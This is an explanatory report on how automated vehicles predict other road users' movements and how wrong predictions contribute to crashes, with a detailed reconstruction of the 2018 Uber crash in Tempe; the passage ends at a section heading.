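# Automated Vehicle Crashes Caused by Wrong Expectations of Other Road Users

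## How automated vehicles predict what other road users will do

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle without continuous human control. Its most visible use in the United States is the robotaxi, a car for hire with nobody at the wheel. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) lists Atlanta, Austin, Las Vegas, Los Angeles and Phoenix among the cities with robotaxi services. Other road users rarely announce what they are about to do, and a car at 45 mph needs well over a hundred feet to stop, so software that responded only to where people are now would often respond too late. The system therefore acts on a forecast of where they will be in the next few seconds.

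The forecast is usually accurate enough to avoid a crash, but some crashes have followed a forecast that missed or misjudged what another road user did next. The two best known happened in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian crossing where the system did not expect one, and in San Francisco in 2023, when another car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi.

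### From sensor to brake

Suppose a man is walking along a sidewalk toward a crosswalk as an automated car approaches. Uber's 2018 test cars are a good example of how such a car predicts what he will do, because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, described their software stage by stage in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

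Detection comes before prediction. Those cars had a lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, with a range of over 100 meters. Their radars reached up to 180 meters, and eleven cameras gave a 360-degree view. The software finds a person-sized cluster of returns in the sensor data and creates an object to represent it.

Classification labels the object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist, or, if it is unknown, "other". Tracking links the object's successive positions into a tracking history, from which the software computes its speed and direction.

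An automated vehicle predicts several possible paths for each road user. Uber's software built these paths from the road user's tracking history and a goal, which is the destination or intention the system assigns to that road user. The software would generally assign a vehicle in a travel lane the goal of continuing along that lane, and could assign a pedestrian approaching a crosswalk the goal of using it. It redrew the paths with each new position.

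The planning stage compares other road users' predicted paths with the car's own and changes the car's speed or path where they cross. Control, the last stage, turns the plan into steering and braking, within limits. Uber's software, for example, would brake no harder than 7 meters per second squared, or 0.71 g, where g is the acceleration of a falling object.

Each stage uses only the output of the earlier stages. If the sensors miss a person, the prediction stage cannot predict that person's path, and the planner cannot brake for a path that was never predicted.

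Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024), in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, sorted the disengagement reports that companies testing in California filed for 2022 and 2023. A disengagement occurs when automated driving stops and a human takes over. Prediction was the largest category, at about 24 percent, ahead of planning at 21 percent and perception at 17 percent. This ranking is uncertain because Apple alone filed 73 percent of the 2022 reports and 49 percent of the 2023 reports, prediction's share rose from 19 to 30 percent between the two years, and human drivers started most of the disengagements, some purely out of caution. The figures also count disengagements rather than crashes. They still support the weaker claim that test drivers and their employers regularly encounter wrong predictions.

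Newer designs separate perception, prediction and planning less sharply. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model in which one part fuses camera, lidar and radar data and another interprets rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle on the road ahead. Both feed a "world decoder" that predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car. Separate onboard software then checks those trajectories. Waymo can train the connected parts together, so where perception ends and prediction begins depends partly on how the system is described. The model still produces predictions as a distinct output, however. A diagram in Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, shows "agent predictions" beside "driving actions" among the outputs.

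In both designs, the "behavior model" is whatever determines which future movements of other road users the system considers and how likely it rates each one. Uber's behavior model included explicit rules about goals, while the model in a system like Waymo's consists largely of numbers set during training, which makes it harder to identify the rule that failed.

### A set of paths with weights

Nobody can tell from a pedestrian's last few steps whether he will turn at the crosswalk, so a useful prediction is a set of possible paths, each with a probability. For example, there might be a 70 percent chance that he walks past the crosswalk, a 20 percent chance that he stops at the curb, and a 10 percent chance that he crosses.

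Li, Balaci and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Trajectory Prediction via Probabilistic Modes and Constrained Optimization*, show one way to build such a set from recorded movements. They sort past trajectories into K clusters, each of which stands for one mode of behavior, and give cluster k the weight

π_k = (trajectories in cluster k) / (all trajectories).

When a new road user appears, the prediction method computes one candidate path for each mode. Each path is a weighted average of recorded trajectories, chosen to fit both the road user's movement so far and that mode.

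This method can fail in both ways. An average of recorded paths always lies within the range of those paths, so the method cannot predict a movement outside that range. It also gives a small starting weight to any mode that few people followed. Li and colleagues cite a mathematical result showing that, as the number of recordings grows without limit, the chance that a new path falls inside the range approaches one, provided that the path comes from the same population as the recordings. They add that no finite number of recordings guarantees this. They also note that other learned predictors can collapse toward a single dominant mode during training, so that the alternatives disappear from the set of predictions.

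If a pedestrian steps off the curb thirty feet short of the crosswalk, the car may drive on for any of three reasons. The system may not have predicted that path at all, or it may have given the path a probability of only one in ten thousand. It may also have given the path a reasonable probability, say 2 percent, but the planner ignored any path under 5 percent.

### What counts as a behavior gap

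A behavior gap is a movement or state of a road user that the behavior model left out, or rated so unlikely that the vehicle did not prepare for it. The definition includes states to cover cases such as a person lying in the road, who may not be moving.

The definition can be put more exactly. Let p(b) be the weight that the behavior model gives to behavior b, with p(b) = 0 if b is missing from the set. Let θ(b) be the weight at which the planner starts to prepare for b, by slowing down or moving over. There is a gap at b when

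p(b) < θ(b).

Real planners trade off competing objectives and seldom use one fixed cutoff, but the comparison still holds. It also shows that a low weight is not necessarily a mistake. Two percent may be correct for the man at the curb, in which case the mistake is using a threshold of 5 percent for something that could kill him. A sensible θ is much lower for a person stepping in front of the car than for a van drifting a foot within its lane.

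From the sidewalk, several quite different failures can look alike:

- **Behavior gap.** A cyclist swings out around an opening car door, and the system had drawn only paths straight along the curb.
- **Failure to detect.** A man in dark clothes stands in front of a dark hedge, and the software never separates him from the leaves. It has nobody to make a prediction about.
- **Faulty planner, correct prediction.** The system gives a 90 percent weight to a bus pulling out from its stop. The planner miscalculates the room that is left and speeds up to pass.
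- **Crash that no driver could avoid.** A tire bursts on an oncoming truck, which crosses the center line a third of a second before impact.

Actual cases can fit more than one category. If the software labels a woman with a stroller as a parked car, an engineer would class that as a perception error. But the software then no longer considers any path on which she walks. The behavior model includes whatever determines which movements are considered, so the error is also a behavior gap. The categories of Khan and colleagues overlap in a similar way. When a driver cuts in without signaling and a crash follows, it can be classed as a wrong prediction by the system or as "other road user behaving poorly", which they count as a factor outside the automated system. The choice depends partly on what the person filing the report thinks a car should be ready for.

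### What one second is worth

Whether a better prediction would have helped is partly a question of distance. The distance a car needs to stop is

d = v·t + v² / (2a),

where v is its speed, t is the reaction time, from the first sign of danger until the brakes act, and a is the deceleration. The first term is the distance covered while reacting, the second the distance covered while braking.

The answer depends heavily on what one assumes for t and a. Road designers are cautious: TxDOT's *Sight Distance*, from the design manual of the Texas Department of Transportation, uses 2.5 seconds and 11.2 feet per second squared (0.35 g). For the average driver, FHWA's *Engineering and Technical Concepts*, a chapter of guidance from the Federal Highway Administration, has 1.1 seconds and 17.71 feet per second squared (0.55 g). The handbook *Autonomes Fahren* imagines an automated car that reacts in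 half a second and brakes at 7 meters per second squared, the same figure as Uber's ceiling. In feet, with each number rounded separately, the formula gives:

| Assumptions | 25 mph: reacting | braking | total | 45 mph: reacting | braking | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road design (TxDOT): 2.5 s, 0.35 g | 92 | 60 | 152 | 165 | 194 | 360 |
| Average driver (FHWA): 1.1 s, 0.55 g | 40 | 38 | 78 | 73 | 123 | 196 |
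| Automated car (*Autonomes Fahren*): 0.5 s, 0.71 g | 18 | 29 | 48 | 33 | 95 | 128 |

Going from 25 to 45 mph multiplies the reaction distance by 1.8 and the braking distance by 3.24, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

Expectation affects the response time, t. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) models human drivers as braking or swerving when events violate their expectations, so it measures t from the moment of surprise. Software has a similar delay between the first evidence of a movement and when the predicted paths include it. A system that already includes the movement among its predictions, and gives it enough weight, can avoid much of that delay.

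Reducing t by one second shortens the stopping distance by 37 feet at 25 mph and 66 feet at 45 mph, however good the brakes are. Suppose a car that brakes at 0.71 g could just stop before reaching a person in the road, but its brakes act one second late. At 25 mph, the person is 29 feet away and the car travels 37 feet before braking, so it hits them at full speed. At 45 mph, the person is 95 feet away. The car travels 66 feet before it begins to slow, and hits them at about 38 mph.

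The car does not always have to stop. Someone walking at 1.4 meters per second crosses the width of a six-foot-wide car in about 1.3 seconds, so mild braking that begins early can delay the car enough for them to get clear.

The formula also shows which crashes no driver could avoid at a given speed. *Autonomes Fahren* gives the highest speed at which a car could still stop for any pedestrian who steps off the curb at a walk. It is about 13 mph for an average driver with a reaction time of 1 second and braking at 5 meters per second squared, and about 25 mph for the imagined automated car. A crash that was unavoidable at 45 mph may have been easy to avoid at 25, and whether the car should have been doing 25 again depends on which behavior it should have been ready for.

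### Who investigates, and what they mean by a cause

The NTSB is an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, determines their probable causes and recommends safety measures, without assigning fault or liability. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, regulates vehicle safety. It sets standards, investigates possible defects and oversees recalls, in which a manufacturer gives formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles.

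According to NTSB's *The Investigative Process*, the board investigates only about 60 accidents a year across rail, highway, marine and pipeline transport, and generally aims to finish each investigation within 12 to 24 months. Few automated vehicle crashes will get an account as detailed as the one for the Tempe crash. For many of the others, the public evidence is a company's crash report or a recall notice.

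The terms in NTSB reports are also easy to misread. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), the board determines "one or more probable causes" of an accident. It lists contributing factors separately. *Removal of "Causes" in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023), by the pilots' federation IFALPA, quotes the clearest definition of a contributing factor, which comes from the international rules for aviation. They define it as something whose absence would have made the accident less likely or its consequences less severe. A single crash can have many such factors, so tracing a crash to a wrong prediction seldom means that the prediction alone caused it.

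IFALPA wants investigators to stop using the word "cause" because, it argues, journalists often read only the stated cause and the word always implies blame. This argument has some merit. The aviation news outlet The Air Current has observed that the NTSB's probable causes have often covered only the acts just before an accident and left institutional failures among the contributing factors. The board departed from that practice in its report on the door plug that came off a Boeing 737 Max 9 in 2024.

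In its report on the Tempe crash, the National Transportation Safety Board gave the human operator's inattention as the probable cause and included Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. It did not list the system's failure to predict the pedestrian's path as a cause or contributing factor, but its findings described that failure as a known kind of limitation whose risk Uber had not adequately managed.

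## What it means to say a behavior could have been modeled in advance

The NTSB's finding about Uber is one part of a broader claim that people often make after such crashes, that engineers could have modeled the behavior in advance. This claim combines five questions, and for a given crash, the answer to any one of them can be no even when the answers to the other four are yes.

### The five questions

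In each example below, the answer is no to the question it illustrates and yes to the other four.

1. Was the behavior known beforehand? It was if it appeared in crash records, research, driving manuals or the company's own test logs before the company released the software. Suppose a new electric skateboard can stop in half the distance of any earlier one, and an automated car runs into the back of it. The software could have represented such a stop, the rider crouched a second before braking, and hanging back slightly would have prevented the crash at almost no cost. But nobody had yet seen a skateboard stop like that.

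2. Could the model express it? It could if the software, as built, was able to give the behavior a weight above zero. Suppose a company's software draws only forward paths for vehicles, and a delivery truck reverses into the car. Everyone knows that trucks reverse, the truck's reversing lights were on for three seconds, and the car could easily have stopped short. No choice of weights would have produced a backward path, however.

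3. Was there evidence in time? There was if the sensors could pick up something that made the behavior more likely than usual, early enough for the car to respond. Suppose a man behind tinted glass throws open the door of a parked car just as the automated car passes. Opening doors are familiar, the software can represent them, and the street was empty enough for the car to pass three feet further out. But nothing distinguished this parked car from the others on the block.

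4. Would expecting it have changed the outcome? The test is a counterfactual, a reconstruction of the crash with one thing changed. Here the change is that the system gives the behavior enough weight from the first evidence onward. Suppose the car is waiting at a red light with vehicles on every side, and its rear sensors detect a truck approaching too fast to stop. The software can predict the collision four seconds ahead, and the car would lose nothing by moving, but it has nowhere to go.

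5. Was acting on it affordable? It was if the response is worth its cost over all the occasions on which the same evidence would trigger it. Suppose a man walking beside a 45 mph road glances at the traffic and then steps out. Slowing sharply at the glance would have saved him. But if only one such glance in 10,000 comes before a step into the road, the car would brake 9,999 times for nothing for each time it mattered, often with other drivers close behind.

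The last test can be put as a formula. Let q be the chance of the behavior given the evidence, H the harm that a response would prevent if the behavior occurs, and C the average cost of responding. C includes the crashes that come from false alarms, when a car brakes or swerves for a hazard that does not exist. Responding is worthwhile when

q·H > C, or equivalently q > C/H.

C/H is therefore a sensible value for θ(b), the weight at which the planner starts to prepare. This ratio is low for easing off the accelerator and much higher for an emergency stop, so the same glance can justify easing off but not an emergency stop.

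A developer may still be at fault even if its software could not have predicted the behavior. If the software could not represent the behavior, that is usually because of how the developer designed it, and the question is then whether engineers at the time knew how to build a better design. If nothing at the scene suggested the behavior, the vehicle could still have taken precautions that are easy enough to take every time, such as giving all parked cars more room. If expecting the behavior would have changed nothing, however, better prediction could not have prevented the crash.

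### Known and unknown scenarios

Carmakers have long had a standard for broken hardware and software bugs, ISO 26262. A behavior gap is usually a different problem, because the car can drive into someone even when every part works as its designers intended. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this problem under the name "safety of the intended functionality".

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) defines a functional insufficiency as a shortfall in the design, either an incomplete requirement or a technical limitation. It defines a triggering condition as the circumstance in which that shortfall leads to dangerous driving. In the case of the reversing truck, the insufficiency is that nobody required the software to consider backward paths, and the triggering condition is the truck backing up.

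The standard sorts scenarios into four classes:

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The developer has identified the scenario, and the system handles it dangerously | The developer has identified it, and the system copes |
| Unknown | Nobody at the developer has identified it, and the system would handle it dangerously | Nobody has identified it, but the system would cope |

*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a review of research on test scenarios, describes the goal as making the class of unknown and hazardous scenarios as small as possible. Developers must explicitly evaluate the risk of known scenarios and show by statistical testing that the remaining risk from unknown ones is low enough. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) cautions that the size of a class represents the number of scenarios in it, not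 their risk, so one common and deadly scenario can matter more than a thousand rare, minor ones. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) notes that developers must also keep monitoring their vehicles after release, which gives them a chance to find scenarios they missed.

The standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk, but it sets no numerical limits on how many hazardous scenarios may remain or how probable they may be.

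Showing that unknown scenarios are rare is also difficult. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, prove a simple result about this. Suppose a system has a fatal crash with a small probability p in each hour of driving, and the developer tests it for 1/p hours. The chance that the test includes no fatal crash is

(1 − p)^(1/p) ≥ e^(−2) ≈ 0.14,

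and when p is very small the actual value is about 0.37. A clean test of that length is therefore weak evidence that the system is any better than p. Shalev-Shwartz and his coauthors, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, put the human rate at one fatality per million hours and argued that society would want a rate a thousand times lower. At 30 mph, a billion hours of testing is 30 billion miles, and they point out that any change to the planning software would mean starting again.

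This argument depends mostly on its very strict target. A test against the human rate needs tens of millions of miles, and Waymo's cars had already driven 56.7 million without a human driver by January 2025, according to the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026). But that total is little evidence about any one rare behavior, which may have come up only a few times.

ISO 21448 also uses "known" in a narrower sense than the first of the five questions does. Under the standard, a scenario is known when the developer has identified it. Many drivers have seen someone in a wheelchair travel in the road because something was blocking the sidewalk, but if a developer never thought of this, it would still be an unknown scenario for that developer. Anyone asking whether a behavior was known therefore has to look beyond the developer's own list.

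### Assumptions written as bounds

Engineers can assume limits on what other road users might do, instead of giving each possible movement a weight, and design the car to be safe against anything within those limits. They then treat every movement within the limits as possible, however unlikely, and all others as impossible.

The engineering standard IEEE 2846-2022 sets out a minimum set of assumptions about how other road users move, such as their highest speed, hardest acceleration or braking, and reaction time. Developers still need values for these assumptions. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) derives limits for four scenarios from traffic data and ties them to a measurable rate of occurrence, which makes the choice behind a limit explicit. If a limit covers 999 out of every 1,000 recorded stops, the designer has decided in advance not to guarantee safety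 in the remaining one.

*Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) notes that the standard contains no procedure for checking whether a vehicle conforms and no rule for how the vehicle itself should behave. The standard also does not guarantee that two conforming vehicles will be safe around each other.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, is a worked-out model of this type. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed it as a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could hurt others. Drivers who allowed for the worst that everyone else might do could never drive, so in practice they assume a reasonable worst case, which RSS expresses in numbers.

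Its simplest rule gives the smallest safe gap between a car and the one ahead:

d_min = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½·a_acc·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a_acc)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max))

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may accelerate at up to a_acc, and it then brakes at b_min or harder. The front car brakes at no more than b_max. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

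Suppose both cars are traveling at 20 meters per second, about 45 mph. Let ρ be 0.5 seconds, a_acc 2 meters per second squared, b_min 6 and b_max 8. Then

d_min = 10 + 0.25 + 36.75 − 25 = 22 meters.

If the rear car starts with a safe gap and responds properly whenever the gap becomes too short, it will never hit the front car. The proof is by induction. Each time the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car must brake at b_min or harder after its response time, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula rules out a collision during that interval. The next interval also begins from a safe situation, so the same reasoning applies to it and every later one.

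Every step of the proof relies on b_max. Suppose the front car actually brakes at 10 meters per second squared. It stops in 20 meters instead of 25, so the safe gap would have been 27 meters. A rear car that kept a gap of 22 meters, and otherwise did exactly what the model allows, can hit the front car at about 17 mph. The front car may also stop much faster than brakes allow, for example by hitting a stationary truck.

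Developers could assume a higher b_max, but this costs road space. With cars five meters long, all traveling at 20 meters per second and keeping exactly the minimum gap, the effect is:

| Assumed hardest braking by the car ahead | Minimum gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 22 m | 2,667 |
| 10 m/s² | 27 m | 2,250 |
| No limit | 47 m | 1,385 |

With no limit on how hard the car ahead is assumed to brake, the rear car has to treat every car ahead as if it were already standing still, and the lane carries about half as much traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and argue that regulators should set the values. The limit regulators choose then determines both which braking counts as foreseeable and how much traffic capacity is given up for caution.

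The formula also helps explain why two conforming vehicles can be unsafe together. The rear car's developer may assume that no car brakes harder than 8 meters per second squared, but another company may build the car ahead with stronger brakes. Even if all the assumptions hold, RSS guarantees only that a car will not cause a collision. Another car can still hit it, for example when it is surrounded by traffic on a highway.

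### The legal test and its simulated driver

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the approval rules for automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on highways at up to 130 kilometers per hour (81 mph). These systems must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The regulation applies only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

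The regulation's guidance on this test covers three situations, in which another vehicle cuts in ahead of the car, a vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals something in front of it, or the vehicle ahead suddenly slows down. A collision in one of these situations counts as preventable if a simulated "competent and careful" human driver would have avoided it. The guidance includes two models of that driver.

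The simulated driver in the first model only reacts. When another car cuts in, the driver starts judging the risk once that car's center is more than 0.375 meters from the center of its lane, because cars normally wander by about that much. Judging the risk takes 0.4 seconds and starting to brake takes another 0.75 seconds, after which the braking increases to 0.774 g over 0.6 seconds. At 130 kilometers per hour, the driver's car travels about 42 meters in the 1.15 seconds before braking starts. The model treats a cut-in as dangerous only if the cars would collide within two seconds at their current speeds.

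The second model represents a driver who anticipates. It compares the gap with two safe distances, calculated much as in RSS, and brakes in proportion to the shortfall. It uses a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, comfortable braking of 4 meters per second squared and maximum braking of 6. It assumes that the other vehicle brakes at no more than 7, the same kind of bound as b_max.

The two modeled drivers can behave very differently. Suppose an automated car is traveling at 25 meters per second (56 mph) when a car traveling at 15 meters per second (34 mph) starts to merge 60 meters ahead. At those speeds, they would collide in six seconds. The first model's driver would see no danger until the gap had shrunk to 20 meters, while the second model's driver would choose to brake at about 3.5 meters per second squared as soon as the merge began. Whether a crash was "preventable" can therefore depend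 on which model the assessor uses.

The simulated driver is a minimum standard, so a crash it could not have avoided is not automatically excused. According to the guidance, an automated system may be able to prevent some collisions that a human could not, and the regulation separately requires the system to avoid any collision it can safely avoid without causing another. Even so, *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) argues that the phrase "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" implies that some risk will remain.

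The guidance is much more detailed on what is preventable than on what is foreseeable. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) proposes using data to find the range of values, such as speeds and distances, that counts as reasonably foreseeable in each type of scenario. The method then uses simulations to estimate how often a skilled and attentive driver would fail to avoid a collision within that range. The paper leaves open the cutoff for "reasonably foreseeable". Data alone cannot determine it, because someone must decide how rare a behavior has to be before a developer may ignore it.

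Neither Uber nor Cruise had to pass this test, so it can serve only as a point of comparison for the crashes in Tempe and San Francisco. The regulation does not cover city streets with pedestrians, and manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles. As of March 2026, the country still had no comprehensive federal rule for automated driving, according to Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

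### Where the newer rules stand

A broader UN regulation, number 185, would cover automated driving in general. A UN forum adopted the text at its session of June 22–26, 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules. UN News (2026) reported that the new rules would take effect in about a month, but the formal timetable for Regulation 185 is longer. On July 30, the United Nations (2026) notified member countries that the draft will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. The regulation was therefore not yet in force in early December 2026, and the earliest it is likely to take effect is the end of January 2027.

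The new regulation keeps the competent and careful driver as its standard but defines that driver more loosely. A proposed clarification in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes the driver as a "general concept". Manufacturers would have to explain how they define and apply the concept, and no single method would count as better than the others. This makes sense for a rule that has to cover far more than three highway situations, but two companies could disagree about whether a competent driver would have expected the same pedestrian to step out.

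Britain is moving in a similar direction. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue a statement of safety principles, which ministers will use when deciding whether a vehicle may drive itself on public roads. The government published a draft in June 2026 with ten principles, one of which is that self-driving vehicles should "predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively". The draft does not list the behaviors a vehicle must predict.

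The draft sets the minimum at the safety of "careful and competent human drivers". In 2022 the Law Commissions, which review the law in Britain, had described two alternatives: being as safe as a human driver who does not cause at-fault accidents, or being safer than the average driver. The choice affects how much foresight a developer needs. A driver who never causes at-fault accidents may still hit a pedestrian who runs out against the light, while a careful driver might have seen the pedestrian edging forward and slowed down. The average driver is a weaker standard, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones.

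Some respondents wanted a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The government decided against one, partly because the first British fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results.

The consultation closed on September 9, 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). ITS UK, a transport technology association, supports the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The principles still appear to be in draft. The full framework is expected in late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarizes a government letter.

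### A kind of behavior and a single event

"Foreseeable" can refer to a kind of behavior or to one event. Suppose a pedestrian on a certain road crosses in front of a car away from any crosswalk about once every 10,000 miles driven. A company whose cars will drive a million miles there should expect about 100 such crossings and can be practically certain of at least one, but the chance on any particular mile is about 1 in 10,000.

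The company can foresee this kind of crossing without being at the scene. That is enough reason to include it in the behavior model, test the car on it and decide how the car should respond. But the car needs evidence from the scene to decide whether to brake at a particular moment.

Courts face the same distinction in negligence cases, and they generally require only that the kind of harm was foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers had left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. A lamp fell in, and the resulting explosion severely burned a boy. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held the workers' employer liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though nobody could have expected the explosion.

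How broadly a behavior is described affects whether it counts as one that could have been modeled in advance, and hindsight tends to make it look more predictable than it was. It is therefore safer to base the description on records from before the crash, which can also show whether the behavior was already known. The car's sensor data from the last few seconds before the crash can show whether there was any sign the behavior was about to happen.

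## Tempe 2018: a pedestrian crossing where the system expected none

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own automated driving system to the car, a Volvo XC90, and the system had been driving for 19 minutes. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but she was looking down toward the center console, where she had put her phone.

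Herzberg was walking from the median toward the right side of the road, as seen from the car. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. The road was dry, the streetlights were on, and the car was in the right-hand through lane, traveling at about the 45 mph speed limit. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet. The system tracked her until the collision but never predicted that she would cross the road.

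### The last six seconds

The NTSB reconstructed the system's classifications and predictions from the car's recorded data. "Static" means the software predicted that the object would not move.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Static | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static | None |
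| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her on the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane | Suppresses braking for one second |
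| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Operator starts to steer left |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had already slowed somewhat, mainly because it was approaching an intersection where it was due to turn right. For the first four seconds, none of the paths the software predicted for Herzberg touched the car's own path, so it did not slow the car for her.

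At 1.5 seconds, the software placed the pedestrian partly in the car's lane but treated her as static, so it planned to pass her on the right. She was walking to the right, so this plan would have steered the car toward where she was heading. The plan was no longer workable 0.3 seconds later. The software then labeled her a bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the car's lane. It recognized the emergency because she was already in front of the car, but it still did not predict that she would cross.

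### How the design choices interacted

Uber's software predicted each object's path from its goal and tracking history. It assigned vehicles and bicycles in a travel lane the goal of continuing along that lane, but it assigned no explicit goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk.

The software also discarded an object's tracking history whenever its classification changed. In effect, it treated the object as new, with no past positions from which to measure its direction. *What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024), an analysis of responsibility for the crash, identifies this loss of path information as the reason the system could not predict the pedestrian's path correctly in time to give a warning.

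The software assigned no goal to objects labeled "other". It assumed they would stay where they were and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. This is reasonable for a traffic cone, but the label covered anything the software had failed to identify, including a person walking.

Uber's software recognized an emergency when avoiding a collision required braking harder than its ceiling of 7 meters per second squared, or a jerk (the rate at which deceleration builds up) above 5 meters per second cubed. It then began "action suppression", holding back braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. Uber told the NTSB that it did this because false alarms could otherwise cause unnecessary extreme maneuvers. The software did not alert the operator when the second began.

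If the danger remained after that second, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began slowing the car gradually, even if braking hard would have made the crash less severe.

These choices made each other worse. The changing labels would have mattered less if the software had kept Herzberg's earlier positions. Even without those positions, the software could have compensated in part by allowing for unknown objects to move. The decision to wait for the operator was also based on the assumption that the software would usually recognize danger early enough for a person to respond.

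Keeping the tracking history might not have been enough on its own, however. The software kept the bicycle label from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact. Herzberg walked about six feet sideways in that time, and the software could use those positions because the label had not changed. Yet it kept predicting that she would travel along the left lane, apparently because the lane goal outweighed her actual movement.

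### What common accounts leave out

Accounts of the crash often blame a single flaw, the software's inability to recognize a jaywalker. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the system could not classify an object as a pedestrian unless the object was near a crosswalk. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) quotes a similar account, in which the car "had not been programmed to classify a jaywalker".

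The NTSB's own wording encouraged this reading. Fortune (2019) quoted its statement that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians." But according to the NTSB's more specific *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software could use observed velocity to predict the path of a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, as long as it continually detected them as a pedestrian. The final report confirms that this path could be a midblock crossing.

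The model could therefore represent a person crossing midblock, but only if the label stayed "pedestrian". The system never gave Herzberg that label. A person walking beside a bicycle has features of both a pedestrian and a cyclist, so the label was likely to be unstable. The NTSB did not fully explain why the system never used "pedestrian". In one passage it attributed this to the lack of a crosswalk, and in another it described object identification as a challenging task for any automated driving system.

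Early reports also simplified how the braking worked. In May 2018 the public broadcaster KQED, citing the NTSB's preliminary findings, reported that emergency braking was not enabled while the computer was in control. The final report showed that the software could brake fairly hard, at up to 0.71 g, if it predicted the collision early enough to avoid it that way.

### Her path from two positions

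Herzberg's path was predictable without knowing what kind of object she was. The northbound road was 51 feet wide where she crossed. The bicycle lane and the two through lanes took up about 31 feet on the right, so the left through lane began about 20 feet from the median curb. The NTSB put her about 10 feet from that curb at 5.6 seconds and just inside the left through lane at 3.9 seconds. Her sideways speed was therefore

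(20 − 10) / (5.6 − 3.9) ≈ 5.9 feet per second,

or about 4 mph, a brisk walk.

The car was then about 243 feet from the point of impact and would reach it in about 3.7 seconds at its current speed. Herzberg would walk another 22 feet in that time, which would put her 42 feet from the curb. The car's lane ran from about 33 to 47 feet from the curb. Assuming that she would keep walking at the same speed was therefore enough to predict that she would be in front of the car.

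Under the same assumption, she would have entered the car's lane about 1.6 seconds before impact. The software first placed her partly in that lane 1.5 seconds before impact. Moving her initial position a foot in either direction changes her estimated speed, but she is still in the car's lane when the car arrives.

This is harder in a moving car, where live sensor data are noisier than the positions from the finished investigation. Radar made the first detection and lidar the later ones, so the software would also have had to match detections from both sensors to the same object. But it did not need to classify that object as a pedestrian, a bicycle or something else.

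### How late a correct prediction could have come

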